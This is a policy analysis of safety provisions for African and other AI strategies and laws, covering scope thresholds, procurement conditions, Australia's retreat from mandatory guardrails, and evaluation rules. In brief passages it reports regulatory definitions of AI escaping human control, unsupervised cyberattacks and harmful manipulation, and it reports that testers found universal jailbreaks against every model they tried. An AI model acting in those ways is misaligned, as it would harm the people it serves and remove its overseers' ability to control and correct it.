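# Safety provisions for national and regional AI strategies: model evaluation, incident reporting, standards and regulators

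## What a continental AI strategy is and what the African Union's says about safety

An AI strategy is a public document in which a government, or a group of governments, sets out what it wants from artificial intelligence (AI) and how it plans to deal with the risks. Much of the text usually concerns growth (skills, data, computing power and investment), and one section covers safety. African governments had published fifteen national AI strategies and policies by September 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and there were two more for the whole continent. One of these is the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which covers 55 states.

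African states are in an awkward position when they write about AI safety. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) describes a continent that often deals with AI through American and Chinese companies and has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. A ministry in Lusaka or Lomé that wants a safe AI system is mostly dealing with a foreign company's product, so it matters a good deal whether its strategy contains commitments that somebody can act on.

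### Strategies, laws, regulations and standards

A strategy creates no legal duty for anyone outside the government that adopts it, so a company faces no penalty for ignoring it, though a minister who does so may face questions in parliament. A legislature passes a law, courts apply it, and a regulator can use it to fine a firm or take a product off the market. "Regulation" usually means the more detailed rules that a ministry or regulator makes under a law, such as the form on which a hospital reports a faulty device. (In the European Union, a "regulation" such as the AI Act is itself a law, which applies directly in every member state without each parliament having to pass its own version.) A technical standard is a document in which engineers and other specialists agree how to make, test or manage something. Following it is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a tender requires it.

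The African Union (AU) has much less power over companies than the European Union. Its Executive Council, made up of ministers from the member states, can adopt a strategy. Its Commission, the permanent staff in Addis Ababa, can set up expert groups, hold conferences and draft model laws for states to copy. The AU can also produce treaties, such as the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data, but a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. It generally takes a national law and regulator to fine a bank for an unfair credit-scoring system or order a hospital to stop using a diagnostic tool.

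A provision is a passage in a strategy or law that commits a named body or firm to a definite act. Four kinds come up again and again in AI safety:

- **Evaluation.** Somebody has to test the system. Before nurses start using a symptom-checking chatbot, for instance, a team puts several hundred questions with known answers to it and counts the dangerous replies.
- **Incident reporting.** Whoever sees a failure has to tell an authority, much as a pilot reports a near-collision even when both aircraft land safely.
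- **Standards.** Buyers and makers work from a shared specification. Wiring standards are the reason a householder can buy a kettle without inspecting the circuit.
- **Institutions.** A public body gets the job of checking, and the powers to do it, like the food inspectors who may walk into a restaurant kitchen.

### The African Union's text

The AU Executive Council adopted the strategy at its session of 18–19 July 2024 in Accra, Ghana. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, provided technical support. Akana and King’ori, in *The African Union’s Continental AI Strategy*, call the strategy a guide for countries writing their own AI rules, which fairly describes its legal weight.

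The executive summary lists five focus areas: using AI's benefits for development, addressing its risks, building capabilities (power, broadband, data, skills), regional and international cooperation, and investment. The main text adds a sixth, an inclusive framework for governance and regulation. The strategy divides these into fifteen action areas. The first ten cover governance, public services, farming and health, start-ups, datasets, media literacy, skills, research and ethics. The eleventh is technical standards meant to keep AI systems safe and secure throughout Africa, and the last four deal with money and partnerships.

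The section on AI safety and security takes up about two of the AU strategy's 63 pages. It defines AI systems as safe and secure when unauthorised people cannot access them, no data leaks, and any breach is detected promptly and contained. This describes good cybersecurity. Segun and colleagues define AI safety more broadly, as the prevention of any unintended harm, from a technical fault to a large social effect. They treat AI security as the narrower job of protecting models, data and infrastructure from malicious interference. A medical tool that recommends the wrong dose without any outside interference is a safety failure that the AU's definition does not cover.

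The strategy's list of threats is wider than its definition and comes from a British government paper on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and sound. It includes cyberattacks, fraud, illegal surveillance, images of child sexual abuse, synthetic media that erode trust in public institutions, and physical danger as AI enters critical infrastructure and military systems. The strategy adds a military risk of its own, that an AI system's false prediction of a conflict may help cause it by leading one side to prepare for it and the other to respond in kind.

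So the word "safety" has at least two meanings within two pages, and the confusion is not limited to Africa. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) argues that the UN Secretary-General wrongly assumed in a July 2026 speech that countries already agree on what AI safety is. Drafters of a national version would do well to define the term in the text.

The safety section of the AU's strategy makes three broad recommendations, one of which is to protect children online through stronger law and better-trained police and regulators. It then calls for five actions: setting up an expert group to assess how AI affects peace and security; building member states' awareness and capacity on that subject; creating a centre of excellence to analyse risks to the digital space, political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure; reviewing and upgrading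 national cybersecurity; and holding an annual conference on AI safety and security.

The safety section does not require anyone to test a model or report a failure. It sets no technical standards either; they appear only in one sentence, as the eleventh action area. Some of the document's more usable ideas are twenty pages earlier, in the governance chapter. That chapter proposes public registers that list the AI systems in use in each country, the people they may affect and any incidents that occur. It also proposes incentives for red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, and independent national institutions that enforce standards and offer redress. A proposed regional ethics board would review research groups' plans for large new AI systems.

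### Seven questions for a provision

Whether a clause is a provision or only an intention is usually easy to tell by asking:

1. Who must act?
2. On which systems?
3. Doing what?
4. By when?
5. Reporting to whom?
6. With what consequence if they do not?
7. Paid for by whom?

This invented clause answers all seven: "From 1 January 2028, public hospitals that use AI to sort patients by urgency must report to the ministry of health, within three days, any case in which the tool's advice contributed to a death or serious injury. The ministry may suspend a tool whose failures a hospital has not reported, and pays for the reporting desk from its own budget." The clause is specific enough that readers can disagree with every choice in it, which they couldn't do with a vague one. For example, three days may be too short, or the ministry may be the wrong body.

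A clause can be useful without answering all seven questions. A clause about a conference, for example, needs a host, a date and a budget, but not a fine. Answering more questions doesn't necessarily make a clause better, because a precise clause can still be bad. The questions help identify what is often missing. Onunwa and Shehu (2025) used a similar test in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* to compare twenty African countries. Their twelve-point rubric includes institutional setup, funding, legal grounding and monitoring.

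The table applies the first five questions to the AU's safety section. The last two rows come from other parts of the strategy that deal directly with safety. The table marks where the strategy names the responsible body only in its opening call for action.

| Clause | Who must act | On which systems | Doing what | By when | Reporting to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Highest standard" of AI safety and security | Not stated | All AI | Ensure it, and coordinate | No date | Not stated |
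| Expert group on peace and security | AU Commission (call for action) | Not stated | Set up the group, which assesses AI's impact | No date | Not stated |
| Awareness and capacity on peace and security | Not stated | Not stated | Raise and build them | No date | Not stated |
| Centre of excellence | Not stated | Not stated; four areas of risk | Designate a centre to analyse risks | 2025–2026 (implementation chapter) | Not stated |
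| National cybersecurity | Member states, by implication | Not stated | Review and upgrade | No date | Not stated |
| Annual conference | AU Commission (call for action) | Not applicable | Host it | Every year; no first date | Not stated |
| Child safety online | Continental, regional and national levels | Not stated | Strengthen the law; train police and regulators | No date | Not stated |
| Technical standards (action area 11) | Not stated | AI systems across the continent | Adopt and implement; no standard named | No date | Not stated |
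| Rules for advanced AI (call for action) | Member states | "Advanced and complex" systems | Develop regulatory instruments | No date | Not stated |

The table has no columns for the two remaining questions because no clause sets a consequence or says who pays. The implementation chapter contains only a general commitment that the AU and its members will invest and seek finance from partners, and a general period, 2025 to 2030, for everything. Only the last row singles out a class of AI systems by how advanced they are, and the strategy does not define "advanced and complex".

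### What the AU has carried out

The strategy's expert group exists, and its history began before the strategy was adopted. The AU's Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts, held its first meeting on AI on 13 June 2024, according to UNOAU's *1214th Meeting on Artificial Intelligence*. This was five weeks before ministers adopted the strategy in Accra. The Council requested an advisory group that would report every six months. Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* treats this group and the strategy's expert group as the same body. The Commission published terms of reference in February 2025, and the group first met on 6 March. It has nine members, according to TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI*, and Itodo's term is four years.

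The group's main products were still unfinished more than a year later. On 16 April 2026 (the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *African Union adopted Communique on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), the AU Peace and Security Council welcomed the group's efforts, noted progress on a policy brief, and asked the Commission to speed up a comprehensive study and a Common African Position, an agreed line for international negotiations. The Council's June 2024 request had set a reporting interval, which the strategy lacks. One case is not enough to conclude that the interval explains the group's progress, since the group also had a council that met regularly and wanted its advice.

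That interest has lasted. allAfrica (2026) reported that AI governance was one of four priorities when the Council met its European Union counterpart in Addis Ababa in November 2026. Little else can be said about the awareness clause.

The annual safety conference that the AU promised in 2024 seems never to have taken place. In August 2025, a year after that promise, Segun and colleagues were still proposing an annual AU-level forum on AI safety and security. The AU has held meetings on AI, however. In November 2024 the AU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, held three days of talks in Cairo on implementing the strategy, attended by twenty AU member states. In 2025 the Commission, the Ethiopian government and the Institute for Security Studies brought together people from over 40 African countries for a dialogue on developing and regulating AI. The title of the official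 account, AU-PIDA's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Prosperity and Collaboration*, suggests that safety was not the main emphasis.

Segun and colleagues reported in August 2025 that Africa had no dedicated research and policy centre on AI safety. The strategy's period for designating such centres of excellence ends at the end of 2026. The University of Cape Town is one possible candidate. Its *Policy & Governance Work* includes rapid research for African governments and technical help at international AI safety forums. More ambitious proposals include a full African safety institute.

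The clauses on cybersecurity, child protection and standards are nearly impossible to check. Segun and colleagues count 39 African countries with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime and 36 with data protection laws. But the AU recorded no baseline in 2024 and named no standard to adopt, so nobody can say which later laws count as the "upgrade" it wanted.

### What the 26.8% figure counts

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the 26.8% figure usually cited for how much African states were doing about AI safety before the AU adopted its strategy. The index covers 138 countries, 41 of them African, and 19 areas of responsible AI, including "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability". In each area, the researchers looked for three kinds of evidence dating from November 2021 to November 2023: government frameworks (such as a policy), government actions,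 and work by non-state actors such as universities and campaign groups.

Segun and colleagues extracted the African results for the safety area. The researchers had found evidence of at least one kind in 11 of the 41 countries (26.8%), and of all three kinds only in Kenya. Africa's average score in this area was the lowest of any region.

The bar for counting a country was low. Kenya's evidence of a framework is a passage in its Digital Masterplan on the need for a future AI plan that would ensure safe systems. Ghana's government was working on a policy. Morocco's national human rights council had published a report with a section of advice on protecting citizens from harm, and Rwanda's AI policy has language on ethical and safety precautions. These are respectable beginnings, but a drafter would find answers to few of the seven questions in them. The abstract of the 2025 paper describes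 what the 11 countries did as "any concrete activity", which seems generous. The 26.8% figure greatly overstates the share of African states with working safety rules.

The figure also has errors in the other direction. Researchers would have missed any unpublished work by ministries, and the sample left out fourteen AU members. In 2024, South Africa published a draft national framework with a section on safety and security, but it came too late to be counted. Most importantly, the data stop eight months before the Accra meeting, so the figure is a baseline and cannot show whether the strategy has had any effect.

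A second edition came out in July 2026. It covers 135 countries from November 2023 to September 2025 (African Wireless Communications, 2026). Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports that 79.5% of the governance indicators in Africa had no legal framework behind them. That figure is a share of indicators, whereas 26.8% is a share of countries, so the two can't be compared to show a trend. TechCabal's account of the same edition gives a better sign of change. National frameworks in the Global South covered 83% more responsible-AI topics than in the first edition, compared with a 35% rise in developed economies. Most of these frameworks are not binding.

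### Is the safety text concrete enough?

Critics soon faulted the African Union's AI strategy for lacking detail on safety. In September 2024 Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, which works on AI safety from an African perspective, published an article whose title asked whether the strategy offered concrete safety proposals or "high-tech hype". Drawing on her article, Segun and colleagues complain that the AU recognised risks such as disinformation but gave little attention to technical measures against them, such as systems for detecting disinformation. Enwereazu (2025), in *AI and Security in Africa*, objected that the passages on security and transparency lack operational detail.

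Other AU documents seem unlikely to supply the detail. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) reviewed 99 AU documents and found mostly broader digital policies and communiqués, with non-binding mandates, overlapping drafts and fragmented coordination.

Defenders of the African Union's strategy can argue that it was never meant to be detailed. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Africa's New AI Strategy* (2024) presents it as a framework to guide governance on the continent, though the organisation's staff helped to shape the strategy. The Wilson Center's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Africa* stresses how much economic, social and political conditions differ between countries. The African Union itself wrote that member states have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning the strategy into national policy, and it listed differences between them in electricity,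 broadband, skills and data laws. This defence is reasonable, because a reporting duty that works in Kenya may have no effect in a country with no data protection authority to receive the reports.

The two camps overlap. Rachel Adams, who leads the Global Center and contributed to the strategy, is also the second author of the 2025 paper that found "severe gaps" in African capacity and governance. That paper calls the strategy a big step forward whose success depends on whether states turn it into enforceable rules.

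For the clauses on cybersecurity, child protection and advanced AI systems, the reply seems right, since only states can make and enforce most of the law. It does not apply to the commitments the AU itself made, because no member state can set the date of the AU's conference or decide which centre the AU will designate and with what budget. The drafters could also be specific, since the chapter on partnerships commits the AU to two forums titled "Financing Responsible AI for Africa" between 2025 and 2030. These details did not make the strategy a law, and the safety section could have included similar ones.

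The reply also depends on states supplying what the AU left out, which some have started to do. The AU counted six stand-alone national strategies in July 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment counted fifteen strategies and policies some fourteen months later, although the two counts may not use the same definition. In *Priorities for Africa*, Tombe and Kilungu argue that regional frameworks need national commitments and strong state institutions behind them. By that measure, the record so far is poor. Of the twenty countries that Onunwa and Shehu examined in October 2025, more than half had published or drafted a strategy, but only a fraction had attached a budget, a law or a way of monitoring progress.

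## Deciding which systems and companies the provisions cover

A ministry that takes up the African Union's call to regulate "advanced and complex" AI systems has to decide early what its rules cover, because a company that cannot tell whether a duty applies to it will probably conclude that it doesn't. Governments can set scope by the model (the computing power used to build it, what it can do, or its developer's revenue), by the use (such as medicine, credit or policing), or by the buyer, in which case the state attaches conditions to whatever it pays for.

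The EU AI Act combines the first two. One part regulates AI systems by their use. It bans a few uses and puts strict duties on a list of high-risk ones, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and sorting emergency patients. The same duties cover AI inside products that already need safety checks, such as many medical devices. The EU has since postponed these duties. The other part covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Providers must document these models, and providers of the largest ones must also evaluate them, reduce the serious risks they find and report serious incidents. This split makes sense because developers cannot foresee every use of their models, and organisations that use them, such as hospitals, cannot examine how they work.

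### Scope by model

A compute threshold is a cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California, New York and South Korea all set it at 10²⁶, a one followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion operations a second, would need about 116 days to perform that many. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵. According to The Asia Business Daily, South Korea took its threshold from a US national security memorandum.

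| Law | Model threshold | Company threshold | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for the largest models) | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission | None | Large models from any provider that sells in the EU | Smaller models, unless their use is on the high-risk list |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶, counting later fine-tuning | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the fuller duties | A handful of the richest developers; a few duties for other frontier developers | Deployers, resellers, smaller models, everyday harm |
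| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | Models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
| South Korea AI Basic Act (safety duties) | At least 10²⁶, and state of the art, and able to cause wide and significant harm | None | No model at all in January 2026, according to the government | Any model that fails one of the three tests, unless its use is high-impact |

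California's law combines a threshold for models with a revenue threshold for companies. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who trains a general-purpose model above the first threshold must publish a short transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer whose group earned more than $500 million in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that these fuller duties apply to about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. New York's law is nearly the same, with identical thresholds according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

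A developer can work out before training starts whether it will cross a compute threshold, which is an advantage over vaguer tests. Outsiders have more difficulty because they rarely see the developer's records. Compute is also only a rough guide to danger. A small model trained with 10²³ operations can kill people if it gives patients the wrong dose. And as training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from less compute, so more models with those abilities will fall below a fixed threshold. California's legislators addressed this with a clause that other governments could easily copy. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

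Revenue thresholds spare small firms the paperwork, but a start-up that has raised billions from investors and has few customers can fall below $500 million in revenue, however powerful its model is. New York first defined "large" developers by compute, then switched to revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the switch narrowed the group with the additional obligations.

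Legislators could instead define coverage by dangerous capabilities, for instance by covering any model that gives expert help with biological weapons. But somebody must then test a model to find out whether the duty to test applies to it. South Korea partly took this approach. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, lists three conditions that a model must meet together: the compute threshold, state-of-the-art technology, and the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or basic rights. Each added condition narrows the law's coverage. When the law took effect in January 2026, the government believed that no model in the world met all three, according to Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Officials expected such models soon, so that assessment may already be out of date.

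### Scope by use

A list of high-risk uses covers a model that rejects loan applications, whatever the model's size. It places duties on organizations close to the people who could be hurt, and a country can write such a list without knowing how a foreign company trained its model. The drawback is that thousands of hospitals, banks and employers have to work out whether their uses of AI are on the list.

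South Korea's experience suggests this is hard. Its law covers ten sectors, and a system must also have the potential to significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. Eichen notes that in several sectors a system is generally not covered if a person with proper authority reviews its output and makes the final decision, though a purely formal review isn't enough. In January 2026 the government took "high-impact" to mean fully automated systems, and said no domestic service qualified. So on the law's first day, its strictest duties, for both models and uses, applied to no known system.

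Lawyers have since found other gaps. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that at a Seoul seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a lender that builds its own AI to assess loan applications. Because the customer receives a loan and the AI stays inside the company, the lender could argue that it does not "provide" AI and so need not tell applicants that AI was involved. Kang did not think this reading was right, but she thought the text left room for it. She also asked whether "loan assessment" extends to setting insurance premiums, and whether "hiring" extends to other decisions about staff.

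A drafter can catch most of these problems in an afternoon by listing ten AI systems that hospitals, banks and ministries in the country already use and checking which ones the draft definition covers. If it covers none of them or all ten, it needs review. The word "use" is also safer than "provide" because it includes the lender.

### Scope by buyer

A government can attach conditions to its own purchases without defining a frontier model or a high-risk use. It can bar ministries from buying an AI system unless the seller accepts certain terms, such as a trial in local languages, a deadline for reporting failures, and a right to suspend the service. In many countries the finance ministry or procurement authority can issue such a rule under existing law, so a strategy could commit to issuing it within months.

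Governments already use procurement to steer the AI market, though not always towards safety. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that since 21 July 2026, public bodies in South Korea have had to give AI products priority consideration when they buy. The same rule could include a safety condition.

Procurement rules cover only what the government buys, so they don't protect a private clinic's patients or apply when a civil servant pastes a case file into a free chatbot. Their effect also depends on how much the seller values the government's business. A ministry that spends $40,000 a year is unlikely to get a large American company to change its standard contract, but it may have more success with a local reseller that wants the business, or by buying jointly with neighbouring countries.

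### What a region that imports its models can require

Most African states cannot order a developer to change how it trains a model, but they can place duties on four groups, each of which responds to a different kind of pressure.

| Who | Duties it can carry out | What gives the duty force | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign provider | Name a local contact; hand over test results; warn of known faults | Market access | The provider may leave a small market |
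| Local deployer, such as a hospital or bank | Check the system on local cases; keep records; report failures; let staff overrule it | Its operating licence | It cannot inspect the model |
| Telecom or cloud reseller | Pass warnings to customers and complaints to the provider; cut off an unsafe service | Its licence, and its contracts on both sides | Customers can go straight to the provider's website |
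| Ministry that buys AI | Refuse systems that fail agreed tests; publish what it uses | Budget and procurement rules; the contract | Only covers what the state pays for |

**Foreign providers.** An importing state can ask for documents that a provider already has to write for someone else. California makes the largest developers publish risk plans and transparency reports, which anyone abroad can read. Incident reports go instead to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies. The law exempts these reports from public records requests and makes no provision for sharing them with a foreign regulator, so a state that wants to hear about failures will have to ask for the reports itself.

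South Korea requires some foreign firms without a local office to appoint a representative whom its regulator can contact. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists the triggers as total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI revenue of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million), or a million daily users in the country. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) objects that such thresholds are arbitrary and that stricter oversight should depend on whether a system is high-impact. This objection is fair for testing and record-keeping, but it seems less convincing for appointing a representative, since a regulator most needs to reach the firms with the most users. If a country of five million people copied the user threshold, however, probably no firm would ever reach it.

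A small economy has little leverage over AI companies when it threatens to restrict access to its market, and it can itself lose access to their models. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reports that South Korea's AI policy chief cited a US export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June 2026 as a reason to build AI at home. If South Korea worries about losing access to a model, a ministry in a smaller economy such as Togo should also plan for its supplier cutting off service.

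**Resellers.** Telecom companies are easier to regulate than overseas developers because they have local offices, staff and a licence they could lose. Australia has taken this route in its online safety law. The Department of Infrastructure's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) sets out a planned duty that would cover chatbots, hosting services and internet providers as well as social media. South Korea goes further with firms that alter what they sell. Under its guidelines, a company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system counts as a developer and takes on a developer's duties. The EU AI Act has a similar rule for a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system. These rules stop a reseller from blaming an overseas company when something goes wrong, but they can also leave a small firm facing questions about training data that only the original developer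 can answer. South Korea lets a business user that has not materially changed a system adopt some of the developer's safety measures as its own, but the user remains responsible for human oversight and record-keeping.

### One chatbot in three countries

Suppose a Californian company trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and sells a health chatbot built on it. A telecom firm adds two local languages and a text-message service, then resells the product under its own brand to the health ministries of three neighbouring countries. In each country, a mother follows the chatbot's advice to give her child an adult dose of a painkiller, and the child ends up in hospital.

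The first country has copied California's law. The developer is covered and has published its risk plan. But the law is about catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, and involve weapons of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack carried out by a model without supervision, or a model escaping control. One child's overdose is not a critical safety incident, so nobody has to report it. The telecom firm has no duties because it did not train the model. If it switches to a cheaper model below the threshold next year, the law won't apply to the product.

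In the second country, which has a list of high-risk uses, coverage depends on how the list is worded. If it includes "advice to patients", the chatbot is covered, but if it includes only "diagnosis", the telecom firm's lawyers will say that the chatbot gives general information. If the chatbot is covered, the ministry has a deployer's duties, and the telecom firm has a provider's duties because it sells the chatbot under its own brand. The regulator can demand records and order a correction, but it needs staff who can read the records, and the telecom firm needs a contract that obliges the Californian company to help.

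The third country has no AI law, but its finance ministry has issued a procurement rule. Under that rule, the telecom firm had to test the chatbot on 300 questions in both local languages before the ministry paid for it. The test may have caught the dosing error. If it didn't, the contract requires the firm to report the case within three days and lets the ministry switch off the service. These protections don't cover a private clinic that uses the same chatbot.

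The health ministry in the third country is the only one certain to hear about the overdose, and a confidentiality clause could stop it from warning the other two countries. Any procurement rule should therefore forbid clauses that prevent a ministry from telling other governments about a safety failure. The African Union could write the standard wording so that its 55 members don't each have to draft their own.

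### The objection that binding rules deter investment or come too early

Opponents of binding rules usually argue that companies will invest elsewhere, and that AI changes so fast that a legislature will fix the wrong definitions in law. They say it should wait until it knows which harms existing laws fail to cover. Several governments have acted on some version of this reasoning. South Korea is deferring most fines for at least a year, and its presidential AI council decided in November 2026 to amend existing laws before writing new ones, according to *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). Australia went furthest by dropping its own detailed proposal.

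In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for developers and deployers of high-risk AI. MinterEllison's *Responsible use of AI* lists most of them, including testing before and after release, human oversight, a way for people to challenge decisions, and conformity assessments. Clayton Utz's *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms* describes one high-risk category, in which firms would judge a system's known or foreseeable uses against a set of principles. The proposal also covered general-purpose models, and the government asked whether to include all of them or only the riskier ones. It offered three legal options: amending individual existing laws, passing a framework law, or passing a single AI Act.

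The proposals in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) were based on consultations that, according to its summary, had shown the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. The Law Council of Australia thought the proposals were thoughtfully prepared, but the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* raised concerns about how the paper defined high-risk and general-purpose AI.

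Australia's proposed mandatory guardrails for AI drew more than 300 responses. *From proposed mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan* (Dogan Kosterit, 2026) reports that industry warned of harm to productivity and innovation. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended AI regulation only as a last resort. Ed Husic, the minister behind the guardrails, lost his post in a reshuffle in May 2025. The *National AI Plan* of 2 December 2025 left out the guardrails and relied on existing laws, with a new safety institute to advise regulators.

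Scimex's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025) includes reactions from specialists who agreed with the decision. Javaan Chahl, an engineer at the University of South Australia, argued that it is almost impossible to define AI precisely enough for a court without also covering ordinary software. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed an approach that first looks for gaps in the law. The Korean lender's case suggests that Chahl's worry is serious, but it is a stronger argument against loose definitions than against duties on, say, a hospital's triage tool.

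Supporters of the guardrails reply that the government had already looked for the gaps and found them. Henry Fraser, of Queensland University of Technology's law school, points out that the proposal followed two and a half years of consultation and expert advice, and that ministers dropped it "with almost no explanation". Supporters also argue that clear rules help business. IAPP reports that Rosie Evans, an investigator at the competition regulator, had argued in March 2025 that voluntary guidance does not give the legal certainty that regulation would.

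There is little evidence on whether binding rules deter investment. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) reports that in 2024 Australia attracted A$10 billion of data-centre investment, second only to the United States, and A$700 million of private investment in AI firms. The government proposed the guardrails that same year, after consulting since 2023, so the prospect of binding rules did not deter all investors. But the figures can't show how enacted rules would have affected investment. Most of the money also went into data centres, which duties on developers and deployers of high-risk systems would hardly have affected.

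The government's later behaviour weakens the argument more than the figures do. In August 2026 the prime minister and state leaders agreed to develop mandatory standards for the energy, water and land that large data centres use, with legislation planned for early 2027. They promised that the standards would bring "consistency and clarity for investors" (National Cabinet, 2026). So the government presents binding rules on data centres as good for investment, although it left out such rules for high-risk AI.

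Australian ministers returned to safety in July 2026, when they announced five priorities: a digital duty of care, privacy reform, safety at work, consumer protection, and a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* names a minister responsible for each, which the AU strategy does not. Fraser was unimpressed because most of the five were old promises, and he doubted the government would deliver even the most useful one, the duty of care.

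Australia's parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care legislation on 25 November. The law covers AI chatbot providers and requires them to protect users from seriously harmful material, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports penalties of 5% of global revenue, a right for users to sue, and an exemption for low-risk small businesses. The US government had objected in September, complaining of rigid design rules and a threat to American companies' business models, among other things (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). Australia passed the law anyway, but a smaller importer might find that kind of pressure harder to resist.

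Within a year of dropping the guardrails, Australia had imposed a binding duty on chatbots through online safety law. The duty deals mainly with harmful content and conduct. Biased hiring tools and faulty diagnostic systems, both natural targets for the guardrails, still fall under the older laws that the 2024 paper had found inadequate.

In a region that imports its models, the argument that regulation deters investment applies more to compute thresholds than to contract conditions. A compute threshold with heavy duties could lead a foreign provider to skip a small market, and would protect few patients. Conditions in a ministry's own contracts are less likely to drive providers away, because a supplier that rejects them loses one sale and can still serve other customers. The claim that it is too early to regulate is also weak for contract conditions, since a ministry can change its terms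 at the next tender.

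## Writing a requirement to evaluate models

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. Large developers run many evaluations before releasing a model, but they mostly decide for themselves which tests to run, who sees the scores and how to respond to a bad one. A legal duty to evaluate takes some of those decisions away from them. The finance ministry in the chatbot example made a start by requiring a test of 300 questions in two local languages before payment, but its rule did not specify who writes the questions, what score is good enough, or whether the telecom firm must test again after switching to a cheaper model.

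### What to test

Some tests measure whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

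Safeguard tests measure how much work it takes to get round a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time the institute's red-teamers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way past those rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. This is progress, but the testers still found a way past every system they tried.

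Reliability tests check whether a product does the job it is sold for, for example by counting a health chatbot's dangerous replies. A model can pass every test for weapons risks and still fail reliability tests, which are the ones that matter for most ministries.

The European and Californian rules for frontier models deal almost entirely with dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised, up-to-date methods, including documented red-teaming, but it does not list the tests. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 supplies much of the detail for companies that sign it. Its safety chapter, which the European Commission describes as relevant only to the few providers under Article 55, names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of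 human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

California's SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to the developer. The developer must publish a risk plan, which the law calls a framework, explaining how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Developers can therefore adopt new testing methods without an amendment to the law. But this approach also gives them a reason to write vague frameworks, because a company that commits to less is less likely to violate its own framework.

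### China's sample sizes and pass marks

China has put numbers into its requirement. Since August 2023, a provider has had to complete a security assessment and register before it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The national cybersecurity standards committee set out the test in a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024, and a national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. These are the 2024 document's figures:

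| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
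| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

An "acceptable" answer is one that avoids 31 listed risks. The list begins with violations of "core socialist values", and much of the assessment is political censorship, so a drafter elsewhere would want a different list. The form of the test is more useful, because any two people can agree on whether a provider drew 300 questions and whether the model refused 285 of them. The last row is especially well designed because it stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything.

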